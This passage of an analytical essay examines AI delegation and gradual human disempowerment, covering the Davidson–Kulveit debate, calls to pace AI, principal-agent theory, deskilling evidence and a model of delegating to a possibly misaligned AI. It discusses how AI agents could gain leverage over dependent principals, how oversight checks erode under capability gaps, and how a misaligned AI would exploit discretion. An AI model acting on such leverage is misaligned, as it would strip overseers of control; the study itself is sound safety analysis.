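In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts parts of the economic and political argument. He accepts that people would stop earning wages if AI did all the work, but argues that they would still receive profits from the companies and land they owned, and could use AI to invest those profits. If AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied systems would push those wages down towards the price of computing power, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson expects economic power to end up with a small number of owners, which he considers a serious but different risk.

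Kulveit replied in the discussion below the post that ownership is only as good as the state that enforces it, so people who live entirely on investments depend more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state. A reply on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that someone who loses her savings can still work, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit also observed that income can belong to someone who has no say over it. For example, British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide the rates or the spending.

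Duvenaud told Wiblin something similar about the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but missed most of the new wealth. He also conceded that he had no conclusive argument that people couldn't keep a small share of income forever. Davidson seems to have the stronger argument about income, but control is a separate question. Owners who can't judge what their AI systems are investing in are principals with a high *R*, and by the uncertainty principle they will tend to give those systems more discretion. This is again an inference from the model.

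Davidson's political objection is that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments could agree on limits. If their AI advisers are truthful, he argues, these people will learn in advance that they are about to lose control. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish a rival who breaks it.

The insurer example partly supports him. An insurer that breaks a joint limit of 4 gains about 0.9 in that round, then loses about 1.1 in every later round if its rival abandons the limit too. An insurer therefore does better by keeping the agreement if it gives the next round at least about half as much weight as the present one. But this assumes that each insurer can see what the other has done. When Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view, he imagined countries refusing to let a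 rival's AI inspect their training data and code, so nobody could verify a promise.

One of Kulveit's co-authors gave other reasons why leaders might fail to cooperate. They would have to divide the gains, and there is no obviously right way to do that. Some might also accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI system take over afterwards. Each leader who took such a deal would make it harder for the others to refuse, because the others need power now to have any later.

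Kulveit doubted that a few dozen people really control large states and companies. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution, and he expected institutions to build AI systems that would serve them too. He again gave the British monarchy as an example of formal power that had stopped being real power. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, Parliament replaced James II, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. If the comparison holds, people with formal power over AI systems would notice the challenge and fight it.

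Much of the disagreement is about whether divergence persists. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite faithful AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unfaithful AI. He adds that refusing to hand decisions to a faithful and more competent AI could be a grave mistake. This is consistent with the spatial model, in which a principal loses nothing by giving full discretion to an agent with *b* = 0. Davidson also expects that people could put millions of AI researchers to work on reducing divergence. The co-author replied that faithful systems may perform worse than unfaithful ones, in which case competition would stop firms from using them even if they were available. Davidson eventually accepted that ordinary competition could make people more eager to hand over decisions, and that this would be dangerous if the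 systems were unfaithful enough.

### Conflict and backlash

A more sociological criticism is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only reinforces the risk and society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He expects organised conflict instead, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

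Jedlička adds that people can react to a technology before it arrives. If enough of them believe that AI is about to escape control, they may force governments to restrict it, making the prediction self-defeating. He calls such a break a social singularity, by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control.

His charge is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation as checks that could slow the process, but argue that AI would weaken each of them. An employer can replace strikers with software, and a state with good enough surveillance can prevent a protest before it starts. They don't explain what happens if people resist early, while those checks still work. Timing therefore matters a great deal, and neither side offers a way to estimate it.

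Duvenaud in effect answers that voters will object but won't get what they vote for. He expects politicians to promise human oversight of AI, then drop the promise once it becomes too great a competitive handicap. He also thinks governments would find today's freedom to protest intolerable if 30 or 40 percent of people had no work and plenty of time. He presents these claims as predictions.

Jedlička's own evidence is mixed. He says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also describes technological choices that became very hard to reverse, such as the width of railway tracks, which supports the case for a ratchet. He allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it, and that a government that suppressed the unrest might entrench the existing order for decades.

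The insurer example suggests that backlash would work if it restrained all the rivals at once. If protests force only one insurer back to a limit of 4, its loss rises from 22.7 to 23.6 and it has good reason to press for a reversal. If protests force both back, both gain. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their institutions differ. That would make it harder for backlash to restrain them all at once. A country with strong opposition to AI might retreat for a while and then face pressure to catch up.

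### Calls for a joint slowdown

In 2026, people who build AI began to say publicly that they would like to slow down but could not do it alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies stated that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that July that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the statement. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented in a personal capacity that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

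Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had taken a similar position in an essay in June. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), it warned that a company or country slowing down alone could make matters worse if less cautious developers carried on. But Lawfare quoted it as expecting to slow or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Anthropic also disclosed in the essay how much it was delegating to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

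In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take one alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Another was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, which would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The other was to agree on limits that included authoritarian countries, which would need diplomacy. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that fear of competition law might deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly help.

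The insurers would say all this too, because each wants both to stay at 4 but neither will do so alone. A company with no intention of slowing down would also say it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, told Outlook Business that Anthropic did not really want a pause and was using the idea as rhetoric before selling shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. But a leader gains from rules that hold everyone in position, and Karpf asks why anyone should trust the company that is winning the race to help set its pace.

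The statements are mostly about how fast companies improve their models, which is not quite the same as how many decisions they delegate. The two overlap when AI does the research, since a company that slowed the AI's work would be narrowing an agent's discretion. The step Anthropic took alone, bringing in outside evaluators, adds oversight but leaves Claude writing as much code as before, so it is weak evidence of a retreat. Better oversight could still lead to one if the evaluators found something alarming.

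Amodei also offers some evidence against a simple ratchet. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes what he calls a race to the top, in which companies compete over safety. When Anthropic hires people who prefer its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become more interested in the same practices. The equivalent in the insurers' case would be customers leaving an insurer that gave its system too much freedom. If enough of them left, competition would reduce delegation. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he grants that the race to the bottom is real too. The essay also mentions an incident hotline between the United States and China, which is a small sign that rivals can agree.

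Even so, Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", in part because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research soon, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research but go as slowly as possible without losing to China. Under this plan, restraint by one side might change what the other side does. The insurers cannot influence each other this way, because they choose once and never talk.

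## The case for instability: competence against control

Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020), in *Competence versus control*, describe a source of change that, unlike rivalry, comes from within the relationship between principal and agent. They observe that most governing is done through intermediaries, and they use the term "governor's dilemma" for the trade-off between an intermediary's competence and the principal's control over it.

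### Leverage over a well-informed principal

Principal-agent theory treats delegation mainly as a problem of information. The agent knows things the principal doesn't, and can use them to escape control. Abbott and colleagues argue that power is the more basic problem. An agent may have expertise, credibility, legitimacy or operational capacity that its principal lacks. The principal loses those benefits if the agent stops cooperating, and may also suffer if the agent causes trouble. Either possibility gives the agent leverage, even over a principal that knows exactly what the agent is doing.

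The spatial model leaves out this leverage because its agency cannot bargain. With *R* = 10 and *b* = 6, the legislature's best limit is 4. If the agency could threaten to stop work unless it got a wider limit, the legislature would accept any limit up to about 12.7, even though it knows *b*. Above that, it would do better without the agency. The agency could never use more than 16.

Abbott and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany. Their chief official, the mayor of the palace, ran the royal household and came to command armies and distribute land. The Carolingian family made the office hereditary. One of them, Charles Martel, governed for his last four years with no king on the throne at all, and in 751 his son Pippin deposed the last Merovingian and took the crown. Closer supervision would hardly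 have helped the kings, since the mayors won their battles in public. The kings' trouble was that the soldiers followed the mayor. (The tale of the powerless kings comes largely from writers such as Einhard, who served the Carolingians and had reason to exaggerate.)

A king could have chosen weaker mayors or controlled them more closely, but his armies would have been led less well. Central banks pose the same problem today. People believe a bank's promise of low inflation partly because ministers can't overrule it, so a minister who gains that power reduces the credibility that made the bank useful.

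### Feedbacks in both directions

The dilemma between competence and control need not cause instability by itself, because the principal could choose the least bad mixture and keep to it. Principal-agent theory roughly predicts that the arrangement will last until something outside it changes, such as the party in power. Abbott and colleagues expect less stability because delegating changes both the agent and the principal.

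Two of their feedbacks concern ability. An agent gets better at a task by doing it (learning by doing), while the principal gets worse at it because it has stopped doing it (atrophy). Both make the agent more valuable and harder to restrain, so a principal may delegate more for the benefits or tighten control out of fear.

A third feedback, over-compliance, begins when the principal tightens control. An official who expects punishment for any departure from instructions will follow them exactly, even when the result is plainly absurd. The principal then gets obedience but bad policy, and so has a reason to loosen control.

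The other two change the agent's aims. In estrangement, an agency's goals move away from its principal's, perhaps because it recruits people with their own professional standards or because its staff resent being watched. In convergence, the goals move closer, as people who work closely together come to see problems the same way. A principal has reason to retreat after estrangement and to delegate more after convergence.

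Abbott and colleagues therefore expect principals to keep readjusting how much control they hold. A principal that favours competence eventually starts to lose control of its agent, so it tightens control. Performance then suffers, the principal relaxes control again, and the cycle repeats. Governments have also reduced delegation in practice, by bringing contracted-out services back in-house and, in Hungary, by regaining influence over the central bank.

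A theory that allows movement in either direction is hard to refute because almost any history fits it. It becomes more informative if it specifies which feedback is stronger and under what conditions.

### A worked example of atrophy

The following example, constructed here with invented numbers, adds atrophy to the spatial model. A ministry starts with *R* = 10 and *b* = 6, so it sets its AI system's limit at *d* = *R* − *b* = 4. Its staff then lose touch with the cases they no longer decide, and *R* grows each period by a quarter of the discretion just granted. The ministry chooses the best limit again each period, without looking ahead. In one version *b* stays at 6, and in the other it grows by 1.5 each period.

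| Period | *R*, with *b* fixed at 6 | *d*, with *b* fixed at 6 | *R*, with *b* rising | Rising *b* | *d*, with *b* rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 12.25 | 6.25 | 11.9 | 9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 2.1 |

The same ministry, following the same rule, gives its system ever more discretion in one case and ever less in the other. Each period's discretion is

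next *d* = 1.25 × *d* − growth in *b*,

so delegation rises whenever a quarter of the present discretion is more than the growth in divergence. With *d* at 4, the tipping point is growth of exactly 1 a period. Discretion would then stay at 4, but any small disturbance would send it up or down, and it would not come back.

Discretion also depends on how far the system diverges at the start. Suppose a second ministry's system also diverges by another 1.5 each period but begins with *b* = 3. Its discretion runs 7, 7.25, 7.6, 7.95. In the third period it has *b* = 6, where the first ministry's system began, but its limit is 7.6 instead of 4. On the retreat view, a given divergence leads to the same discretion whatever happened before. With atrophy, discretion also depends on the past, because the staff forget their work while they rely on a system that is faithful early on.

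The ministry can delegate more and still become worse off. When *b* stays at 6, its average loss rises from 21.6 to 25.6 over the four periods, although the system is no worse than before. The loss it would suffer without the system rises much faster, from 33.3 to 63.6. By the second period, the loss would be 40.3 without the system and 36 if the system had unlimited discretion, so a supplier who could threaten to withdraw the system could obtain unlimited discretion for it.

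Retreat also hurts the ministry. When *b* rises by 1.5 a period, the ministry stops delegating altogether in the sixth period. By then *R* is 13.4, and the ministry loses 59.8 by deciding without the system, compared with 33.3 if it had never delegated. If the staff relearned their work and the supplier reduced *b*, the ministry could delegate again, which would produce the back-and-forth that Abbott and colleagues expect.

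How fast *R* would really grow depends on how much skill people lose when they hand work to AI.

### Do doctors lose skill?

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

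Budzyń and colleagues compared these unassisted examinations with ones from the three months before the system arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were about 31 percent lower in the later group. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

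The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. Differences between the patients seem less serious. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower detection, but included more men, which would raise it.

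The doctors' workload is a stronger rival explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI system was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas even if their skills had not declined.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors,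 it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after its removal. Neither group's share differed significantly between the two periods without AI.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. The less experienced doctors had gained many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss.

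Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A doctor who expects the screen to mark suspicious spots may search less carefully on a day when it doesn't, then readjust once the system is permanently removed. If so, a hospital that gave up AI would see only a brief drop in performance, a much weaker obstacle to retreat than the one in the worked example. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on the system, since it didn't improve their results.

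*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the Polish finding as a signal, meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. That seems right. The medical evidence is a reason to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but it does not establish that using AI permanently weakens that performance.

### Do programmers and others learn less?

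Experiments on learning give clearer results, partly because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill that someone supervising AI-written code most needs. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

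Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who left all the coding to it averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. But these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so keener learners may have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin also tested people minutes after the task, so we can't tell what they would have known a year later.

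A larger set of experiments found that people also tried less hard after losing access to AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on fractions and reading, with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first experiment, people who had lost access to an AI assistant solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 74 percent for people who had never had it. They also skipped more problems, 20 percent compared with 11 percent.

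That comparison was flawed. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 667 people, tested everyone before any of them had access to AI. The gap shrank but remained significant, with AI users solving 71 percent of the final problems and people without AI solving 77 percent. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The loss was concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. Participants had no financial reason to try hard, so some of the effect may come from irritation at losing a convenient tool.

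Other results also depend on how people use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment on logic puzzles in which people asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help stopped. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite competition teams. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one experiment that found no later loss of skill, and another in which a tutor designed to guide high-school students avoided most of the harm.

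For delegation, failing to learn skills may matter more than losing them. Experienced claims staff might remember their work for years, but they retire, and their replacements may never have decided a difficult claim unaided. *R* would then rise even though nobody had forgotten anything. This extrapolates from short experiments to whole careers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why nobody has yet tested it well: controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, and the vast records of AI use don't show what people have learned.

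### What an organisation chooses to forget

Organisations can let human skill fade even when they foresee the loss. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses both an automated checker and human experts to find errors in its work. Keeping the experts in practice costs money. As the checker improves, extra human skill catches fewer further errors, so the organisation pays for less of it.

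In the model's numerical illustration, an organisation with a weaker checker detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works, and one with a stronger checker detects 99.3 percent. When the checker first fails, the first organisation still detects 75 percent, but the second detects only 21.5 percent because it has kept no routine practice. The second organisation's managers foresaw this loss of skill and judged that preventing it would cost too much. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real organisations, but they answer the objection that a ministry with more foresight than the one in the worked example would avoid atrophy.

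Lost skill can come back in this model. The organisation starts retraining at once, and the gap between the two shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods. But if retraining takes four periods to have any effect and a tenth of existing skill fades each period, an organisation that must never fall below one unit of skill has to start with 1.372 units. A plan to retrain staff after withdrawing an AI system therefore gives no protection until the retraining takes effect.

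Some regulators require people to keep practising. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their licences active. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. In the worked example, a similar rule for claims staff could hold *R* at 10, which would keep discretion at 4 as long as *b* did not change. Someone must also check that the practice happens. Gan and Gan report that American government auditors found in 2016 that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, although it had encouraged airlines three years earlier to let them do so.

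### Which feedbacks carry over to AI

Abbott and colleagues wrote about agents who are people or organisations, so extending their theory to AI is an inference. Part of the Merovingian story needs an ambitious agent, because a mayor had to want the crown to take it. Atrophy doesn't need ambition, since claims staff can forget their work just as easily when the system that replaced them is a simple program with no goals.

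Dependence alone can also create leverage. A ministry that cannot pay benefits without its AI system will tolerate a lot from it, whether or not the system can make demands. The supplier can make demands, and may do so over price, access or the terms of the next contract. In that case the ambitious agent is a company, and the older theory applies fairly directly.

Learning by doing requires an agent that improves, but the agent need not be ambitious. Software that applies fixed criteria, as New Zealand's ministry says its own does, does not improve by deciding claims. When a supplier retrains its system on past cases, the supplier gains much of the knowledge and therefore much of the leverage. Officials over-comply because they fear blame, but a program may do something similar without that fear, by applying a rule literally to a case its designers never imagined.

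Estrangement is the feedback most likely to work differently with AI, because resentment and professional pride require something like human motives. Divergence can still grow without such motives, as it did in Australia when the law on job seekers' payments changed and the software didn't. Convergence can happen if the supplier adjusts a system to fit the ministry's aims. It can also happen in the wrong direction, if managers begin to judge claims work by whatever the software measures. The ministry would then see *b* fall even though the system was deciding claims exactly as before.

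If this is right, AI without aims of its own would produce the feedbacks that deepen dependence more reliably than those that provoke distrust. Delegation would then be more likely to ratchet up than in Abbott and colleagues' human cases, except where visible errors provoked the distrust that quarrels otherwise would. AI systems with their own aims would give principals more reason to retreat but could also make retreat harder.

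Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that retreat might fail altogether if the agent became capable enough. On this account, delegation works now because the principal can monitor the agent, assess its performance and revoke its authority. A legislature may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but it can still question the governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. These checks are partly independent, so one can make up for the weakness of another. Rost argues that they would all weaken together if the agent were far more capable than any human institution, because each depends on the principal's own ability to judge the agent. The agent would also understand the principal much better than the principal understood the agent.

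Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job and that officials have the legal power to suspend or replace it. Even then, officials would have to know when to use that power, and they might be unable to tell without the system whether their measures of success still made sense.

However, the argument is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a capability gap radical once the overseer can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to keep the checks working. Rost also considers only a single system, and concedes that several systems with different aims might check one another. It is unclear how close any real principal is to a radical gap. A more capable agent could bring one closer, but so could atrophy of the principal's own expertise. A ministry might reach a radical gap without changing its software if enough of the people who understood the claims left.

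## Whether growing capability outweighs distrust

The retreat and ratchet views differ partly over which of two effects in delegation theory is larger. If AI systems become more capable and their preferences also diverge further from those of the people delegating to them, the uncertainty principle implies giving them more discretion and the ally principle implies giving them less.

In the spatial model, the best limit on discretion is *d* = *R* − *b*, so it rises when uncertainty (*R*) grows by more units than divergence (*b*). If both double, from *R* = 10 and *b* = 6 to *R* = 20 and *b* = 12, the best limit also doubles, from 4 to 8, although the ministry now has far more reason to distrust its system. Divergence can even grow by a larger percentage than uncertainty without causing a retreat, as long as it rises by no more units.

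Whether delegation has doubled depends on how we measure it. At the best limit, the share of cases in which the system gets the outcome it prefers is still *d*/*R*, or 40 percent. But the system can now move policy twice as far, and the outcome it prefers is 12 away from what the ministry wants instead of 6.

### When capability counts as uncertainty

*R* depends on the gap between the agent's information and the principal's, so a more capable AI system does not always increase *R*. A system that decides the same claims faster or more cheaply leaves *R* unchanged, though the ministry may have other reasons to use it more. If the system explains its findings well enough for staff to check them, *R* may fall. *R* rises when the system detects something nobody could detect before, or when staff no longer understand something they once did.

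These two kinds of increase can lead to the same discretion but leave the ministry in very different positions. Suppose that outcomes vary for two unrelated reasons. The first can shift them by up to 10 in either direction, and the second always shifts them by 10, up or down. Initially, the AI system detects only the first kind of shift, nobody can observe the second, and *b* is 6. The ministry sets the limit at 4, and its average loss is 121.6. A new version of the system then detects both kinds, but *b* is 12. The ministry raises the limit to 8 and its average loss falls to 86.4, so it gains from the new system's greater capability even though the system is less faithful.

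Suppose instead that the ministry's own staff had already been correcting for the larger shifts, so the ministry started with a loss of only 21.6. If those staff leave and the new version takes over their part of the work, the limit again rises to 8 and the loss is again 86.4, but this time the ministry is much worse off than before. A rise in discretion is therefore weak evidence of whether delegation is going well.

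Distrust can also lead a principal to learn more. *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* (Gailmard 2001) presents a model in which divergence leads the legislature to become more expert itself, and so to delegate less. If the ministry responded to a *b* of 12 by training specialists who brought *R* down from 20 to 15, the limit would fall to 3, lower than where it began. The ministry's expertise would grow rather than atrophy, but the ministry would have to pay for expertise in work it has already handed over.

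Some evidence suggests that uncertainty matters more than divergence in practice. According to Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, Craig Volden's 2002 study of a welfare programme in the American states found no link between delegation and divided government. But Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, count Volden's work as strong support for the uncertainty principle. They also cite evidence that firms in riskier environments leave more decisions to lower levels. Roider, in *Delegation, Risk, and Project Scope*, derives the same relationship from a model in which the principal may prefer to delegate only if outside risk is large enough. However, risk is a rough stand-in for *R*, because a volatile market can be as obscure to a local manager as to head office.

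### Exceptions to the ally principle

Under the ally principle, a principal prefers to appoint a less divergent agent and gives a less divergent agent more discretion. One of these claims can be true when the other is false, and most of the known exceptions affect only one of them.

In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that few results in this field depend on principals disliking risk. Many depend on a less noticed assumption, that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the agent chooses. That may be false if, for example, officials know what a familiar rule will do but can only guess at the effects of a new one. Jo reports that Bendor and Meirowitz also showed that a principal may not prefer the agent whose policy preferences are closest to its own if agents differ in competence or are not fully informed.

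Suppose that *R* is 10 and the ministry can choose between two systems. The first has *b* = 2 but sees the shock only half the time. When it doesn't see the shock, it aims for what it wants on average. The second has *b* = 4 and always sees the shock. With the best limit for each, the ministry loses 20.4 with the first system and 11.7 with the second, so it should choose the second even though that system diverges more. This is probably the most important exception for AI because competing systems can differ a great deal in capability, though that is an inference.

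Uncertain implementation affects the other half of the principle. Jo describes a model by John Huber and Nolan McCarty in which officials know what to do but carry it out unreliably. The legislature still prefers a closer agent, but it gives a more distant one greater discretion. An official who is likely to break a tight rule by accident has little reason to try to follow it, so a looser rule may work better. By inference, a ministry might loosen the rules for an error-prone AI system without trusting it any more, but only if the system or its supplier responds to penalties.

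The spatial model also assumes that the agent has expertise. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, instead let officials decide whether to acquire expertise that is hard to gain and worth little outside their job. Some officials care about policy (zealots) and others don't (slackers). The legislature cannot tell which is which, but it can reward expertise with discretion, which only zealots value. Either nobody becomes an expert, or zealots do and then shift policy toward their own preferences. The legislature would prefer an expert slacker, who would carry out its wishes faithfully, but slackers have no reason to become experts.

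An AI system might resemble that expert slacker. It acquires its general skills in training, before any ministry has offered it discretion, so it can become competent without caring about policy. Its supplier is more like Gailmard and Patty's officials. Learning one ministry's rules and records costs money and is of little use elsewhere, so a supplier may want a long contract or a wide role in return. Both comparisons are inferences from a model of civil servants.

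A principal may prefer an agent that disagrees with it if the agent will be lobbied. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) adds an industry that presses the agency to weaken its rules. Suppose Congress wants a strictness of 6, the industry wants 0, and lobbying lowers the result by 2. An agency that also wants 6 would produce a strictness of 4, and one that wants 8 would produce 6. With *R* = 10, a Congress that cares only about policy sets a limit of 8 for the agency that agrees with it and 10 for the stricter one.

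Jo finds something similar inside agencies. Suppose the principal wants an outcome of 0 and an agency's staff want 5. Overruling the staff takes effort, so the head of the agency does it only when the outcome is more than 3 away from what he wants. If he wants 0, the staff can choose 3 without being overruled, but if he wants −3, they can go no higher than 0, which is what the principal wants. By inference, a ministry whose software refuses too many claims might do better with reviewers who lean towards approving them, since reviewers won't bother to correct every small error.

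Both of these are exceptions to the ally principle only if *b* measures the gap between what the principal wants and what the agent wants. For AI, it is best to define *b* as the gap between the outcomes the agent produces and those the principal wants. The stricter regulator then has a *b* of zero, and the ally principle still holds. But a ministry that vetted an AI system in isolation could get *b* wrong, because the outcomes also depend on the people around the system.

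Anesi and Seidmann change a more technical assumption, that outcomes can vary along an unbroken range. In their model there are only a few kinds of case, and the principal gives the agent a list of permitted decisions. Suppose claimants are equally likely to need $0, $100, $200 or $300 a week. Only the AI system can tell which, and it wants to pay everyone *b* more than they need. Anesi and Seidmann's formula gives these lists:

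| Divergence *b* | Payments the ministry should allow | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $60, $180, $260 | 3,800 |
| $140 | $70, $210, $270 | 5,700 |
| $160 | $90, $230 | 7,700 |
| Over $200 | $150 | 12,500 |

When *b* rises from $120 to $140, the system keeps its three options, and all three move towards its preferred outcomes. It loses an option only if *b* rises further. The ministry always does better with a less divergent system, so it still prefers to appoint an ally. As the number of types of case grows, the result approaches that of the ordinary model, so this exception matters mainly when there are only a few distinct types.

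Anesi and Seidmann also show that a principal can do better with a less expert agent, so greater capability can hurt the principal even if divergence stays the same. Suppose the system with *b* = $120 can no longer tell people who need nothing from people who need $100. Its preferred payment to these people now averages $170. If the ministry allows only $80 and $260, which are equally far from $170, the system pays them $80. A fully informed system would have given $260 to everyone who needed $100. The ministry's average squared error falls from 3,800 to 3,000 because the system knows less. Anesi and Seidmann find the same effect with a continuous range of cases, whenever delegation is worthwhile at all.

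### When nobody knows whether the AI is aligned

In the models so far, the principal knows *b*. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who does not know whether an AI system is aligned (it maximises the designer's payoff) or misaligned (it minimises that payoff). Both kinds of AI understand perfectly how their information relates to outcomes. In the main example, the AI chooses which patients receive a treatment. The designer gets 1 for each treated patient who benefits, −1 for each treated patient who doesn't, and 0 for each untreated patient. The designer knows what share of each age group would benefit but not which patients.

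The designer can fix how many people the AI treats in each group and restrict how much the AI's information reveals about who would benefit. Suppose that four in nine patients aged 18 to 39 would benefit, and the AI has unrestricted information but must treat exactly four ninths of the group. An aligned AI treats everyone who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, while a misaligned AI treats only people who would not, for a payoff of −4/9. Fixing the number limits the damage slightly, because a misaligned AI could otherwise treat all five ninths who would not benefit. But with unrestricted information, each unit of best-case gain still comes with a unit of worst-case loss, whatever number the designer chooses. A designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should therefore leave the AI out.

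Restricting the information improves this trade-off. Suppose the designer puts five eighths of the weight on the worst case and withholds enough information that no patient looks less than one third likely to benefit. The AI must treat one sixth of the group. An aligned AI can still pick people who all benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. A misaligned AI still helps at least a third of those it treats, so the worst payoff is −1/18. The weighted total is 1/36, which is better than the zero the designer gets by treating nobody.

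In a group where most people would not benefit from treatment, the best restriction lets the AI learn for certain that a patient would benefit, but not that a patient would be harmed. In a group where most people would benefit, so that the designer's default is to treat everyone, the best restriction lets the AI learn for certain that a patient would be harmed, but not that a patient would benefit.

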